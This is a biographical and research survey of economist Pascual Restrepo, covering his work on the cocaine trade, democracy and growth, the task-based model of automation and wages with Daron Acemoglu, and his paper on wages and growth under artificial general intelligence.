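# Pascual Restrepo: career and research on automation, AGI and work

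## Education, university posts and early research

Pascual Restrepo is a Colombian-born economist and an associate professor at Yale University. He studies how technology, particularly automation, affects employment, wages, inequality and growth. He wrote many of his best-known papers with Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who co-advised his doctorate. Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics for research on political and economic institutions.

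Economists who study AI read Restrepo largely because he and Acemoglu developed a way to model what happens to workers when machines take over some of their tasks, and tested it on US data, some years before chatbots made the subject popular. In a later paper, he applied the same style of reasoning to the limiting case, an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Fortune (2026), in an article on that paper, called him "one of the field's foremost researchers on automation and labor markets".

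Restrepo's research uses three terms throughout. A task is a piece of work needed to produce something, and either a worker or a machine can do it. A bank clerk, for instance, may count cash, check identities and judge loan applications, which are three separate tasks. Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. The cash machine took over one of the clerk's tasks and left the others. The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers, with the rest going to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. Suppose a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If automation lifts income to 110 while total pay stays at 60, the labor share drops from 60 percent to about 55 percent. A falling labor share therefore doesn't imply falling wages, and Restrepo's models often predict one without the other.

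The facts Restrepo wants to explain are mostly American and cover about six decades. His invited lecture for the International Economic Association, *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape* (Restrepo, 2025), opened with the growth of real wages since the 1960s for five education groups, from people who never finished high school to people with postgraduate degrees. He then turned to men aged 25 to 54, whose labor force participation has declined since the 1970s and 1980s, most of all among those without a college degree. He said it "seems unlikely" that this decline is good news, with men working less because they have all they want, as John Maynard Keynes once expected of rich societies.

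### Training and appointments

Restrepo's earliest paper listed on the bibliographic service RePEc is *Crime and Conspicuous Consumption*, written with the economist Daniel Mejía. It appeared in 2010 in the working-paper series of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, Colombia. He started his PhD at MIT in 2011, when people there were already talking about robots and just beginning to talk about artificial intelligence. "At that time, it sounded like this cryptic thing ..." he recalled in *A New Age of Automation?*, a June 2024 magazine profile from Boston University.

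He completed his doctorate in 2016. Acemoglu and the macroeconomist Iván Werning advised his thesis, *Technology and labor markets*, which he submitted under his full surname (Restrepo Mesa, 2016). Its first chapter presents a theory of unemployment caused by a mismatch of skills. This was also the subject of his job market paper, the research that a finishing doctoral student shows to hiring departments. The economics blog Marginal Revolution highlighted that paper and introduced him as "one of the stars from MIT".

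Restrepo then spent a postdoctoral year at the Cowles Foundation, a research center for economics at Yale. His World Economic Forum profile from that time lists his fields as macroeconomics and political economy, and gives 2017 as the year he would join Boston University as an assistant professor. He has since stopped presenting political economy as one of his fields, and his MIT Stone Center profile lists labor and macroeconomics. Most of his automation papers with Acemoglu came out while he was at Boston University. In May 2023 the university promoted him to associate professor with tenure "for his outstanding research, teaching, and service" (*Prof. Restrepo promoted to Associate Professor with tenure*). He moved to Yale in 2024.

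His main post there is in the economics department. He also has appointments, 5 percent each by RePEc's count, at the Economic Growth Center and the Cowles Foundation, where he had been a postdoc. Outside Yale, his National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) profile lists him as a research associate of that US research network, and he is a research affiliate of the MIT Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work. Besides the International Economic Association lecture, he was invited to speak at Boston University's Gitner Family Lecture on what it means to be human in a world of AI. The university's announcement quoted him as saying that the critical question about new roles is whether they "will generate enough demand for workers with diverse skills" or benefit only a select few.

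### The seat on Anthropic's council

Restrepo's affiliation with Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council matters for how people read his recent work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the council on 28 April 2025, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*. Members advise the company on AI's effects on labor markets, growth and "broader socioeconomic systems", and suggest where to extend the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's research on how people use AI in their work. Hendrick (2025) reported that the council had ten members in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. One of them, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, takes no pay for the role, to keep his independence as a researcher.

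Restrepo has sat on the council since 9 May 2025. He disclosed this on the first page of his paper on artificial general intelligence, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), giving the date and the council's name but not mentioning pay. The connection is relevant because Anthropic sells AI systems whose distant successors are the subject of the paper. Restrepo also borrows a metaphor from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei: "a country of geniuses in a data center". The results do not obviously favor the company, however, since *We Won't be Missed* predicts that labor's share of income will shrink towards zero while the owners of computing resources collect almost everything. Its argument is a chain of mathematical propositions, so readers can check each step and dispute the premises directly.

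### The cocaine trade

Before he studied automation, Restrepo worked on violence and the state. He wrote several papers on the economics of the war on drugs with Mejía, who taught at the Universidad de los Andes, and continued this work during and after his doctorate.

The best known is *Scarcity without Leviathan*, by Juan Camilo Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, which circulated in 2014 and appeared in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2020. It examines whether a shortage makes an illegal market more violent. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who used "Leviathan" for the sovereign power that keeps people from attacking one another. A drug market has no such power to enforce contracts or protect property.

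In the model, cocaine users do not cut back much when the price rises, so a shortage raises the price by proportionally more than it lowers the quantity. For example, if a 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by half a percent and police remove a tenth of the supply, the price rises by about 23 percent and traffickers as a group earn about 11 percent more. In a legal trade the extra revenue would be profit, but nobody enforces ownership in the cocaine trade, so the cartels fight harder for the routes.

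Testing this on Mexican data alone would be difficult, because violence in Mexico may itself disrupt the supply of drugs. The three economists therefore used cocaine seizures in Colombia, Mexico's main supplier. The monthly timing of those seizures should have little to do with conflict among Mexican cartels. They found that violence in Mexico rose in months when Colombian seizures made cocaine scarce. The effect was larger in municipalities that were near the US border, had several cartels, or strongly supported the governing party, the PAN. They estimated that the decline in supply from Colombia could account for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009.

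That figure leaves most of the increase to other causes. It also depends on a month-by-month relationship holding over years, during which cartels and smugglers had time to adapt. Even so, the direction of the result is troubling for drug policy, because a successful seizure in one country can lead to deaths in another.

Other papers studied the drug trade within Colombia. In *Bushes and Bullets* (2013), Mejía and Restrepo asked whether cocaine production causes violence or is just more common in places that are violent anyway. They compared municipalities with and without land suited to coca as outside demand for Colombian cocaine rose and fell. When demand rose, coca growing and violence increased more where the land was suitable.

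Mejía, Restrepo and Sandra Rozo studied whether spraying coca from the air reduces its cultivation. In 2006, after Ecuador complained of harm on its side of the border, Colombia promised not to spray within ten kilometers of the frontier. Fields just inside and just outside that zone are otherwise much alike, so the researchers could estimate the effect of spraying by comparing coca growing in the two areas. Each extra hectare sprayed reduced cultivation by 0.022 to 0.03 hectares. Planes therefore had to spray roughly 33 to 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca, too little effect for the program to be worth its cost. Using a separate model of Plan Colombia, the large US-backed campaign against the drug trade, Mejía and Restrepo found that a dollar spent on stopping shipments reduces the cocaine that reaches buyers by several times as much as a dollar spent on destroying crops.

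### Democracy and growth

At MIT, Restrepo worked on whether democracy is good for the economy. Many economists had thought its effect neutral or mildly harmful. A Spanish-language article in the Chicago Policy Review gives China and the decline of the Arab Spring as examples of why people might doubt its benefits. Restrepo wrote *Democracy Does Cause Growth* with Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and James Robinson. The paper circulated from 2014 and appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019.

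Simply comparing democracies with autocracies is of little use here, since the two groups differ in many other ways. Comparing a country with its own past is better, but countries tend to become democratic after an economic slump, and slumps usually end in a recovery. Depending on the years chosen, a careless before-and-after comparison can make it look as if democracy caused the recovery or the slump.

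The four authors dealt with this by building the recent path of income into the estimate. With annual data for 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, they related GDP per capita in a given year to whether the country was a democracy and to its GDP per capita in each of the four preceding years. They also allowed for a fixed difference between countries and for shocks common to all countries in a year. In symbols, with *y* for the logarithm of GDP per capita and *D* equal to 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise:

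*y*(t) = β·*D*(t) + γ₁·*y*(t−1) + γ₂·*y*(t−2) + γ₃·*y*(t−3) + γ₄·*y*(t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

Here β is the immediate effect of democracy, and the γ terms measure how much income in one year carries over into the next. Because each year's gain adds to income in the following years, a small immediate effect can build into a large one. The long-run effect is β divided by one minus the sum of the γ terms. In the baseline estimate, β is about 0.8 percent and the γ terms sum to roughly 0.96, so democracy eventually raises a country's income about 20 percent above what it would otherwise have been, with most of the gain coming within 25 years.

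In a 2016 column for a general audience on Ideas for India, Restrepo and his coauthors called this a "robust and sizeable pro-growth effect". They had some grounds for calling it robust, since two other methods produced similar numbers. One gives more weight to autocracies whose recent economic history resembles that of the countries that democratized. The other uses the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, as it did in Latin America and Eastern Europe. This method assumes that a regional wave affects a country's growth only by making the country more likely to democratize, which is debatable because neighbors also share markets and crises. The long-run figure is also sensitive to the carry-over. With the same β, a sum of 0.95 instead of 0.963 would lower the total from 21 percent to about 16.

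The same four economists also studied redistribution in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013). They found that democracies collected more tax as a share of GDP, but they found no reliable effect of democracy on inequality.

### From mismatched skills to automation

Restrepo Mesa turned from these interests to technology in his thesis. Its first chapter considers an economy in which new technology creates novel jobs that require skills most workers do not yet have. Workers can retrain, but the adjustment can still be slow and inefficient. Searching for workers is costly, and the few suitable people are harder to find because the skills for novel jobs are not yet standardized, so firms create fewer of these jobs. During the adjustment, the economy reacts more strongly to any general shock.

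The second chapter applies this idea to the Great Recession. The United States had been losing routine-cognitive jobs (office work that follows set procedures) outside manufacturing since the mid-1990s, and the loss sped up during the recession. Local labor markets more exposed to this decline did worse in those years, and the decline interacted with the temporary fall in demand for goods and services. Economists have long disputed whether unemployment in a recession comes from weak demand or from a changing economy, and on Restrepo Mesa's evidence the two compounded each other.

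As in the Colombian papers, Restrepo takes a change that comes from outside and compares what happens in places with more and less exposure to it. He and Acemoglu used the same approach a little later to estimate what industrial robots did to American jobs.

He wrote the third chapter with Acemoglu, on the more general question of how automating jobs affects employment, wages and labor's share of national income. In 2016 they circulated *The Race Between Machine and Man*, on the same question, as an NBER working paper.

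## The task model built with Daron Acemoglu and its tests

Restrepo told Boston University that he "was skeptical" of a story people worried about automation are often told, that the Industrial Revolution changed the nature of jobs and everyone gained. One reason was that it didn't fit the rise in wage inequality he saw in the data. In their 2018 *American Economic Review* paper, *The Race between Man and Machine*, he and Acemoglu worked out when that story holds and when it fails.

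### How automation and new tasks move wages

In most older models, technology makes workers or machines better at what they already do. A task model treats production as a list of tasks divided between workers and machines, and technology can change which tasks each does. Acemoglu and Restrepo order the tasks by labor's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest, along a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, so its length is always one. Machines do every task up to a threshold *I*, and people do the rest. Automation raises *I*. The invention of new tasks in which people have an advantage raises *N*, and the most outdated tasks drop off the bottom.

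In the simplest version, each task receives the same share of spending. Workers then earn a share *N* − *I* of all income, and with *Y* for output and *L* for the number of workers, the wage is:

*W* = (*N* − *I*) · *Y*/*L*

Automation changes both parts of this expression. It shrinks *N* − *I*, because workers have fewer tasks left, and the resulting fall in demand for labor is the displacement effect. It also raises *Y*, because firms automate a task only when a machine does it more cheaply. Lower costs let output expand, which increases demand for labor in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. If the amount of capital is fixed, a small rise in *I* changes the wage, in proportion to the size of that rise, by:

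ln(cost of the task with labor ÷ cost with a machine) − 1/(*N* − *I*)

The first term is the productivity effect, which grows with the cost saving. The second is the displacement effect, which does not depend on how good the machine is.

If people do 60 percent of tasks and firms automate a further 1 percent of all tasks, displacement alone lowers wages by about 1.7 percent. If the machines are 10 percent cheaper than the workers, the productivity effect raises wages by only about 0.1 percent. The machines would have to cut the cost of those tasks by roughly four fifths to keep wages from falling. Acemoglu and Restrepo call barely profitable machines "so-so" technologies. In their model, these are worse for wages than much more productive machines that do the same tasks.

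The result is less bleak when capital can grow. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) explains that automation must raise average wages if markets are competitive and investors supply all the capital firms want at a constant return. Some groups of workers can still lose, but only if the cost savings are small and the displaced workers cannot easily move to other tasks.

Restrepo, Benjamin Moll and Lukasz Rachel examined the assumption of a constant return on wealth in *Uneven Growth*, published in *Econometrica* in November 2022. In their model, automation raises that return, so part of the gain goes to people who already own assets, while wages at the bottom can stagnate. Automation therefore creates inequality between owners and workers as well as between different kinds of workers.

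Unlike automation, new tasks raise both output and labor's share of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, call them the "more powerful countervailing force" because they "reinstate" labor in new activities. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, the two kinds of innovation can also balance each other. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheaper, so inventors have less reason to replace workers and more reason to create tasks for them. The labor share can then stabilize even as automation continues. But if capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run, firms end up automating every task.

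There is some evidence for both forces. Restrepo's review describes work by David Autor and colleagues (2022), who compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations since 1940. Employment grew in occupations where patents seemed to help workers provide a service and shrank where patents resembled the workers' tasks.

### Robots and local jobs

Industrial robots make a good test case because they clearly take over tasks that people used to do, such as welding, painting and packaging. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied the effect of robots in 722 US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry had 38 percent of all robots in use.

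The available figures count robots by industry and country, so the two economists had to estimate each area's exposure. For each of 19 industries, they took the growth in robots per thousand workers, adjusted for growth in the industry's output, and multiplied it by the industry's share of local employment. Then they added up the results. If a tenth of an area's workers made cars, and carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry would contribute two robots per thousand to the area's exposure.

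American firms might buy robots because of a labor dispute or a local slump, which could itself affect jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics, and each area's mix of industries in 1970. This isolates the part of adoption that comes from better technology, unless some other shock hit the same industries on both continents. They controlled for one obvious possibility, competition from China. They also found that the exposed areas had not followed different trends from other areas between 1970 and 1990. Other capital and information technology did not have the same negative effects as robots, which supports the model's distinction between machines that take over tasks and other equipment.

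One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, relative to an area with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs lost in shops and construction as local spending fell. The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42 percent for wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. These national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between areas. The 2017 working paper version of *Robots and Jobs* estimated the national effects at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

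These national totals are modest, although robots hurt some places badly. If 60% of the population works, a fall of 0.2 percentage points lowers that share to 59.8%, which is far from mass unemployment.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, much as in the United States, but total employment in the exposed regions did not fall. Young workers went into business services instead. Restrepo suggests that displacement was similar in the two countries but that German regions kept more of the productivity gains, perhaps because they also build and install robots. This explanation would fit the model, but he offered it after the results were known. The German result does at least show that robots do not always reduce total local employment.

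### Why firms that buy robots often grow

Studies of individual companies, by contrast, seem to suggest that robots create jobs. With Acemoglu and Claire Lelarge, Restrepo found that French manufacturers that adopted robots raised value added by 20 percent and employment by 10 percent, with no change in average pay. Studies of Spanish and Danish firms also found employment gains of about 10 percent.

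Restrepo answers that adopters cut their costs and take customers from their rivals. If a firm that adopts robots hires 10 people while its competitors dismiss 15, comparing them makes robots look good for employment, even though five jobs have been lost overall. The French and Spanish studies found that adopters grew and their competitors shrank as a result. Labor's share of value added also fell at the adopting firms, as the task model predicts. In Denmark, Anders Humlum (2020) found that the share of wages going to production workers fell by 20 percent within five years of adoption. The growth of adopting firms is therefore weak evidence against the American estimates.

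A French study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) is harder to dismiss. They found that when foreign suppliers of automation equipment became more productive, French firms imported more of it as a result. Employment rose in those firms and in their industries as a whole, and the labor share did not change. In Finland, Hirvonen and colleagues (2022) also found that subsidies for advanced machinery increased employment without changing the labor share.

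Restrepo replies that these investments were mostly not automation in his sense. Many of the French firms were already customers of the suppliers, so they may have bought more or better machines for tasks that machines already did. The Finnish firms bought machinery to make new products. This is a reasonable reading of each case, but if economists classify an investment as automation only after seeing the labor share fall, the prediction that automation lowers the labor share can never fail. Testing it requires a separate record of which tasks moved from workers to machines, and such records rarely exist.

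Two studies of automation patents reached different results depending on which patents they counted. Mann and Püttmann (2023) found that US areas with more exposure to automation patents gained jobs. Coelli and colleagues (2023) counted only patents for technology that could replace workers in their current tasks, and found that exposed areas lost jobs. Restrepo acknowledges in his review that researchers do not yet know what share of tasks firms have automated in the last ten years, or whether the pace has increased since the 1980s.

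The labor share of the US economy has fallen since the 1980s, but the median firm's labor share has not. In *Not a Typical Firm*, published in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in April 2026, Joachim Hubmer and Restrepo offer an explanation based on automation. Automating a task has a fixed cost, which pays off only for a firm that produces on a large scale. Large firms automate and their labor shares fall, while the typical firm changes little. Because large firms account for so much of output, the national labor share falls too.

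### Which workers lost ground

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (*Econometrica*, September 2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the US workforce into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and place of birth. They then estimated how much of its work each group had lost to automation, including robots, between 1980 and 2016.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how far labor's share had fallen in each of 49 industries. They kept only the part of the fall predicted by the spread of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery, which accounted for about half of the differences between industries. They then assigned the loss to groups of workers according to who did routine work in each industry, defining routine jobs as the third of occupations with the most routine content. A production worker without a degree in a heavily automated industry therefore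 has high exposure, while a manager in the same factory does not. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, and people with postgraduate degrees lost very few.

In a group that lost a further 10 percent of its tasks, wages fell by about 15 percent relative to other groups, and the employment rate fell by 4.4 percentage points. Differences in exposure explain about half of the change in wages across groups, a large share for one variable given that economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and rising demand for graduates. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation raised the general level of wages by about 6 percent over the period, so a group's wages could fall relative to others' without falling in absolute terms.

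The measure requires the strong assumptions that only routine tasks were automated and that every group within an industry lost them at the same rate. It also relies on the fall in the labor share, which some economists attribute to companies gaining market power and charging higher markups over their costs. Restrepo's main reply is that most of the fall happened in manufacturing, where markups rose least. He and Acemoglu also found that the link between automation and industry labor shares remains after controlling for markups, sales concentration and the decline of unions. Market power is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though other changes could still have hurt routine workers in the same industries.

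Group averages also hide who bears the loss. Restrepo's review cites a study by Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) of US cities that replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Women who already had the job became less likely to work at all, and many who kept working had to take lower-paid occupations. Later cohorts of young women found other work and were just as likely to have a job. The economy adjusted within a generation, but many of the original operators did not recover their losses.

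Restrepo has since studied another source of wage gaps. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), written with Tarek Hassan and Aakash Kalyani, links the extra pay of skilled workers to the pace of technological change. If educated people are better at working with new technologies, a burst of invention can widen the wage gap even when machines take over no tasks. The gap may then narrow as the technologies become familiar, so some of what looks like lasting damage from automation could be temporary.

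### Automating the best-paid jobs

The studies above assume that people with the same skills earn the same wherever they work. But some jobs pay more than others for the same skills, because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. A worker rent is the difference between a worker's pay and what they could earn in their next best job. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) studied what happens to these rents when firms automate. They first circulated the paper in 2024, and it appeared in the May 2026 print issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, according to Dizikes (2026) in the MIT News article *Study*.

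Firms have the most to gain from automating jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. As Acemoglu told MIT News, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine does the job for $24. The firm saves $3 by replacing the worker, who loses $7. If wages elsewhere reflect what people produce, the economy uses $24 of resources to free up a worker who will produce only $20 in the next job. The firm's profit rises, but the economy's output, net of the machine's cost, falls.

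The theory predicts that, within a group of similar workers, automation reduces wages most in the upper middle. Those at the bottom have no rents to lose, so their pay falls only as demand for the whole group falls. Those higher up also lose their rents, but losses are smaller at the very top because some well-paid tasks can't be automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16 percent between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group, and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th. Automation can therefore make wages more equal within an exposed group even as it widens the gaps between groups.

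One objection is that the better-paid members of a group may have more skill or less pleasant jobs. To allow for unpleasant work, Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages using a 1977 survey of job quality, which lowered their estimate of the rent in automated jobs from 37 to 28 percent. For a more direct test, they identified high-rent jobs by other signs, such as low quit rates and large pay cuts for people who lost them. Groups exposed to automation had moved out of those jobs faster than other groups. Across both methods, they estimated the typical rent in an automated job at about 35 percent.

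They conclude that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. The ordinary fall in demand for labor contributes 42 percentage points, and the loss of rents the other 10. The loss of rents therefore explains about a fifth of automation's contribution and about a tenth of the total rise, not about a fifth of the total, as Dizikes wrote.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) also documented a decline in worker rents, but attribute it to workers' loss of bargaining power. The two explanations overlap, since a firm that can threaten to automate has more bargaining power over wages. A loss of bargaining power alone would not easily explain why the losses are concentrated in the groups that lost the most routine tasks. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo treat rents as fixed. If workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, they would still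 lose the rent, but the firm would have no reason to install an inefficient machine.

The most striking claim in the paper is about productivity. Automation should have raised it by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of rents cancelled 60 to 90 percent of this gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent. A simplified version of their formula shows where the range comes from. Let *r* be the rent in automated jobs relative to the group's average and π the proportional cost saving from automation. If displaced workers do not push others out of their tasks, the share of the gain that disappears is:

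(*r* − 1) / (*r* · π)

With their values of 1.35 for *r* and 30 percent for π, 86 percent of the gain disappears. With the lower rent of 28 percent, 73 percent disappears. If automation actually saved 50 percent, only about half the gain would disappear. The wage data directly support the finding that firms target well-paid jobs, but the claim that this wasted most of the benefit of automation depends heavily on one assumed number, the amount of money the machines save.

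## Wages and growth when computers can do all work

Workers who lost tasks to robots or software could still move to tasks that machines could not do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo asks what happens when computers can do those tasks too. He wrote the paper for an NBER conference volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and finished it in October 2025. The paper models production as a set of tasks, as his work with Acemoglu does, but inventing new tasks no longer gives workers lasting protection from automation.

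### The two premises

Compute is the number of computations the economy can perform per unit of time. In the model, one worker does one unit of a task per period, and a computer system needs α units of compute to do the same. With *L* workers and *Q* units of compute on a task, the amount that gets done is:

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

The first premise is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. α can therefore be enormous but not infinite. Knowing how to automate a task doesn't mean it pays to do so. The second premise is that total compute, though finite at any moment, grows without bound.

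Restrepo applies the first premise even to work that involves bodies or feelings, where many readers will doubt it. For physical work, he lets computers control machinery and counts the energy they use as part of compute. For care and therapy, he argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Such a system might cost far too much to run, in which case α would be high but still finite.

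The second premise extends a historical trend. He cites estimates that the world's computers performed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ now, and could one day reach 10⁵⁴. His results only require compute to become very large, so a distant physical limit would not invalidate them.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable for output to grow without limit. Restrepo suggests that it might include energy production, food and shelter, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work doesn't have to expand for output to keep growing, and its price doesn't have to rise without limit. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. He offers these lists only as illustrations, since the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what people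 will want in the future.

The July draft of Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) used the term "accessory" where the final version uses "supplementary". Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin disagreed about another of the paper's terms, "bottleneck", in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Fradkin, who attended the conference, reported that participants wanted a different word because they use "bottleneck" for the step in a current process that still needs a person. Benzell, who had Restrepo on his dissertation committee, liked the term and took it to mean work that other inputs cannot easily replace.

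In the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, the value of a fixed input keeps rising as output grows, unless other inputs are perfect substitutes for it. Every task in such an economy is therefore a bottleneck under the formal definition. Work is supplementary only if there is a ceiling on what one more unit of it will ever be worth.

Firms eventually automate every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, the number of workers would limit its output, and an extra unit would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. The cost of producing that unit with compute would not keep rising, because compute would be getting more abundant. Eventually the value would exceed the cost, and firms would automate the task. Supplementary work can stay with people because its value may never reach the cost of doing it with compute.

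This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from specializing even if one is better at everything. In his conference slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo replied with the example of an economy where AI makes the bread and people make the wine. Only the bread supply grows with compute, so it soon becomes worthwhile to use some compute to make wine. Ricardo's theory allows this, since a large enough country can produce both goods while its small trading partner specializes.

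### Why wages stop growing

Once computers can do all bottleneck work, a worker who does a task frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. Workers and compute then form a single pool, measured in compute. Under the model's assumption of constant returns to scale, doubling every input doubles output, so output is proportional to the size of this pool.

People add most to the pool by doing the most compute-hungry task they can. The compute needed to replicate a worker in that task is the worker's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. Output approaches:

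*Y* = *A* · (*Q* + total CEU of workers) + *N*

Here *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. *N* is the contribution of people whose most compute-intensive work is supplementary and stays with humans. The sum in brackets excludes these people. *N* has an upper bound, because firms would automate this supplementary work if it were worth more than the compute needed to replace it.

Workers in the first group earn *A* × CEU, the value of the compute they save, and those in the second earn less. Neither wage grows with *Q*, while the income from compute, *A* × *Q*, grows indefinitely, so the labor share falls towards zero.

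For example, suppose output is the square root of *X*₁ × *X*₂, so that both tasks are bottlenecks. One unit of the first task takes 1 unit of compute, one unit of the second takes 4, and 10 workers can do either task. Before AGI, five people do each task, output is 5 and the wage is 0.5.

With enough compute, everyone moves to the second task, where each worker saves 4 units. The pool is then *Q* + 40. Splitting it equally between the two tasks gives the highest output, (*Q* + 40)/4. This split is possible once *Q* reaches 40, because half the pool is then at least as large as the workers' contribution to the second task. The wage is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the labor share is 40/(*Q* + 40).

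| Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| 360 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 3,960 | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |

The example also explains the title. If half the workers had stayed at home before AGI, output would have fallen from 5 to 2.5. With 3,960 units of compute, it would fall from 1,000 to 995.

Suppose the economy also has supplementary work, done by five singers who can do nothing else and who each add 0.8 to output. If replicating one singer takes 20 units of compute, and those units could produce 5 elsewhere, nobody would use them for singing. The singers therefore keep their jobs and earn 0.8 each, however rich the economy becomes.

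It is unclear how many people would be in the singers' position. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reported Restrepo's argument that "most human work won't be automated". The paper describes it as an intriguing possibility that much of today's work "may never be automated". It also covers the case where all work is a bottleneck and computers take part in every task.

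### Smooth and jagged transitions

The path to this economy depends on whether compute or know-how is scarcer. Restrepo analyzes both extremes, assuming that all work is a bottleneck and that adding compute to one part of the economy makes labor more valuable elsewhere.

In a compute-binding transition, people know how to automate a task before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. For each group of workers, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. The group's wage falls while its members gradually leave a task, then recovers until automation of the next one begins. Total wages rise throughout. In the example, the wage stays at 0.5 while the first 10 units of compute replace workers in the first task. It then rises to 1 as compute grows from 10 to 40, because all the workers now do the second task and compute does more and more of the first task to combine with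 their work.

In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Suppose compute has reached 360, but only people can do the second task. Output is then 60 and the wage is 3. When an algorithm for the second task arrives, output jumps to 100 and the wage drops to 1. Workers whose last task has not yet been automated can thus earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as an algorithm can do that task.

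Restrepo thinks the real path could mix the two. He adds in his slides that a few very valuable uses of AI, such as science, might absorb so much compute that other jobs change slowly.

### AI in science

In the basic model, output grows at the same rate as compute. The paper then lets computers do research as well, which raises the level of technology, *Z*. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, so the growth rate of *Z* is proportional to:

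(scientific work) / *Z*^β

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once computers can do all scientific work, the top of this fraction grows as fast as compute. For technology to grow steadily, *Z*^β must keep pace, so *Z* grows at 1/β times the rate of compute. Better technology also makes the compute used in production more effective, and the two effects add up:

growth of output = (1 + 1/β) × growth of compute

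If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 percent a year, technology grows by 10 percent and output by 30 percent. This can continue even while the population shrinks. In earlier growth models of this type, progress depends on the number of human researchers, and therefore on population growth.

Restrepo also calculates what share of compute should go to science. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 2 percent and logarithmic utility (a common assumption about how people value extra consumption), the long-run share is about 31 percent. The share should be higher at first if scientific knowledge lags behind the available compute.

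Growth in this model is fast but never explodes, because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a constant rate whatever happens in science. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on building compute, better technology would speed up the building, the extra compute would speed up science, and the growth rate itself would keep rising. Fradkin made a similar point on the podcast, saying that nothing in the argument stops an AI from starting an automated AI factory and tripling itself within a week. Scarce inputs could slow such a loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, data, and compute for training and experiments among the possible constraints, and how much each one matters depends on how easily the others can replace it.

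### Can total wages fall below their old level?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before. In the example, if one of the ten workers moves to such a zone and divides the day between the two tasks, they produce 0.5, the old wage, while the AGI economy loses the 1 that they were adding to its output. If the economy was already using its resources efficiently, the move cannot raise total output, so the worker cannot produce more in the zone than the economy loses. The average wage must therefore be at least as high as before AGI, although people with particular skills may earn less.

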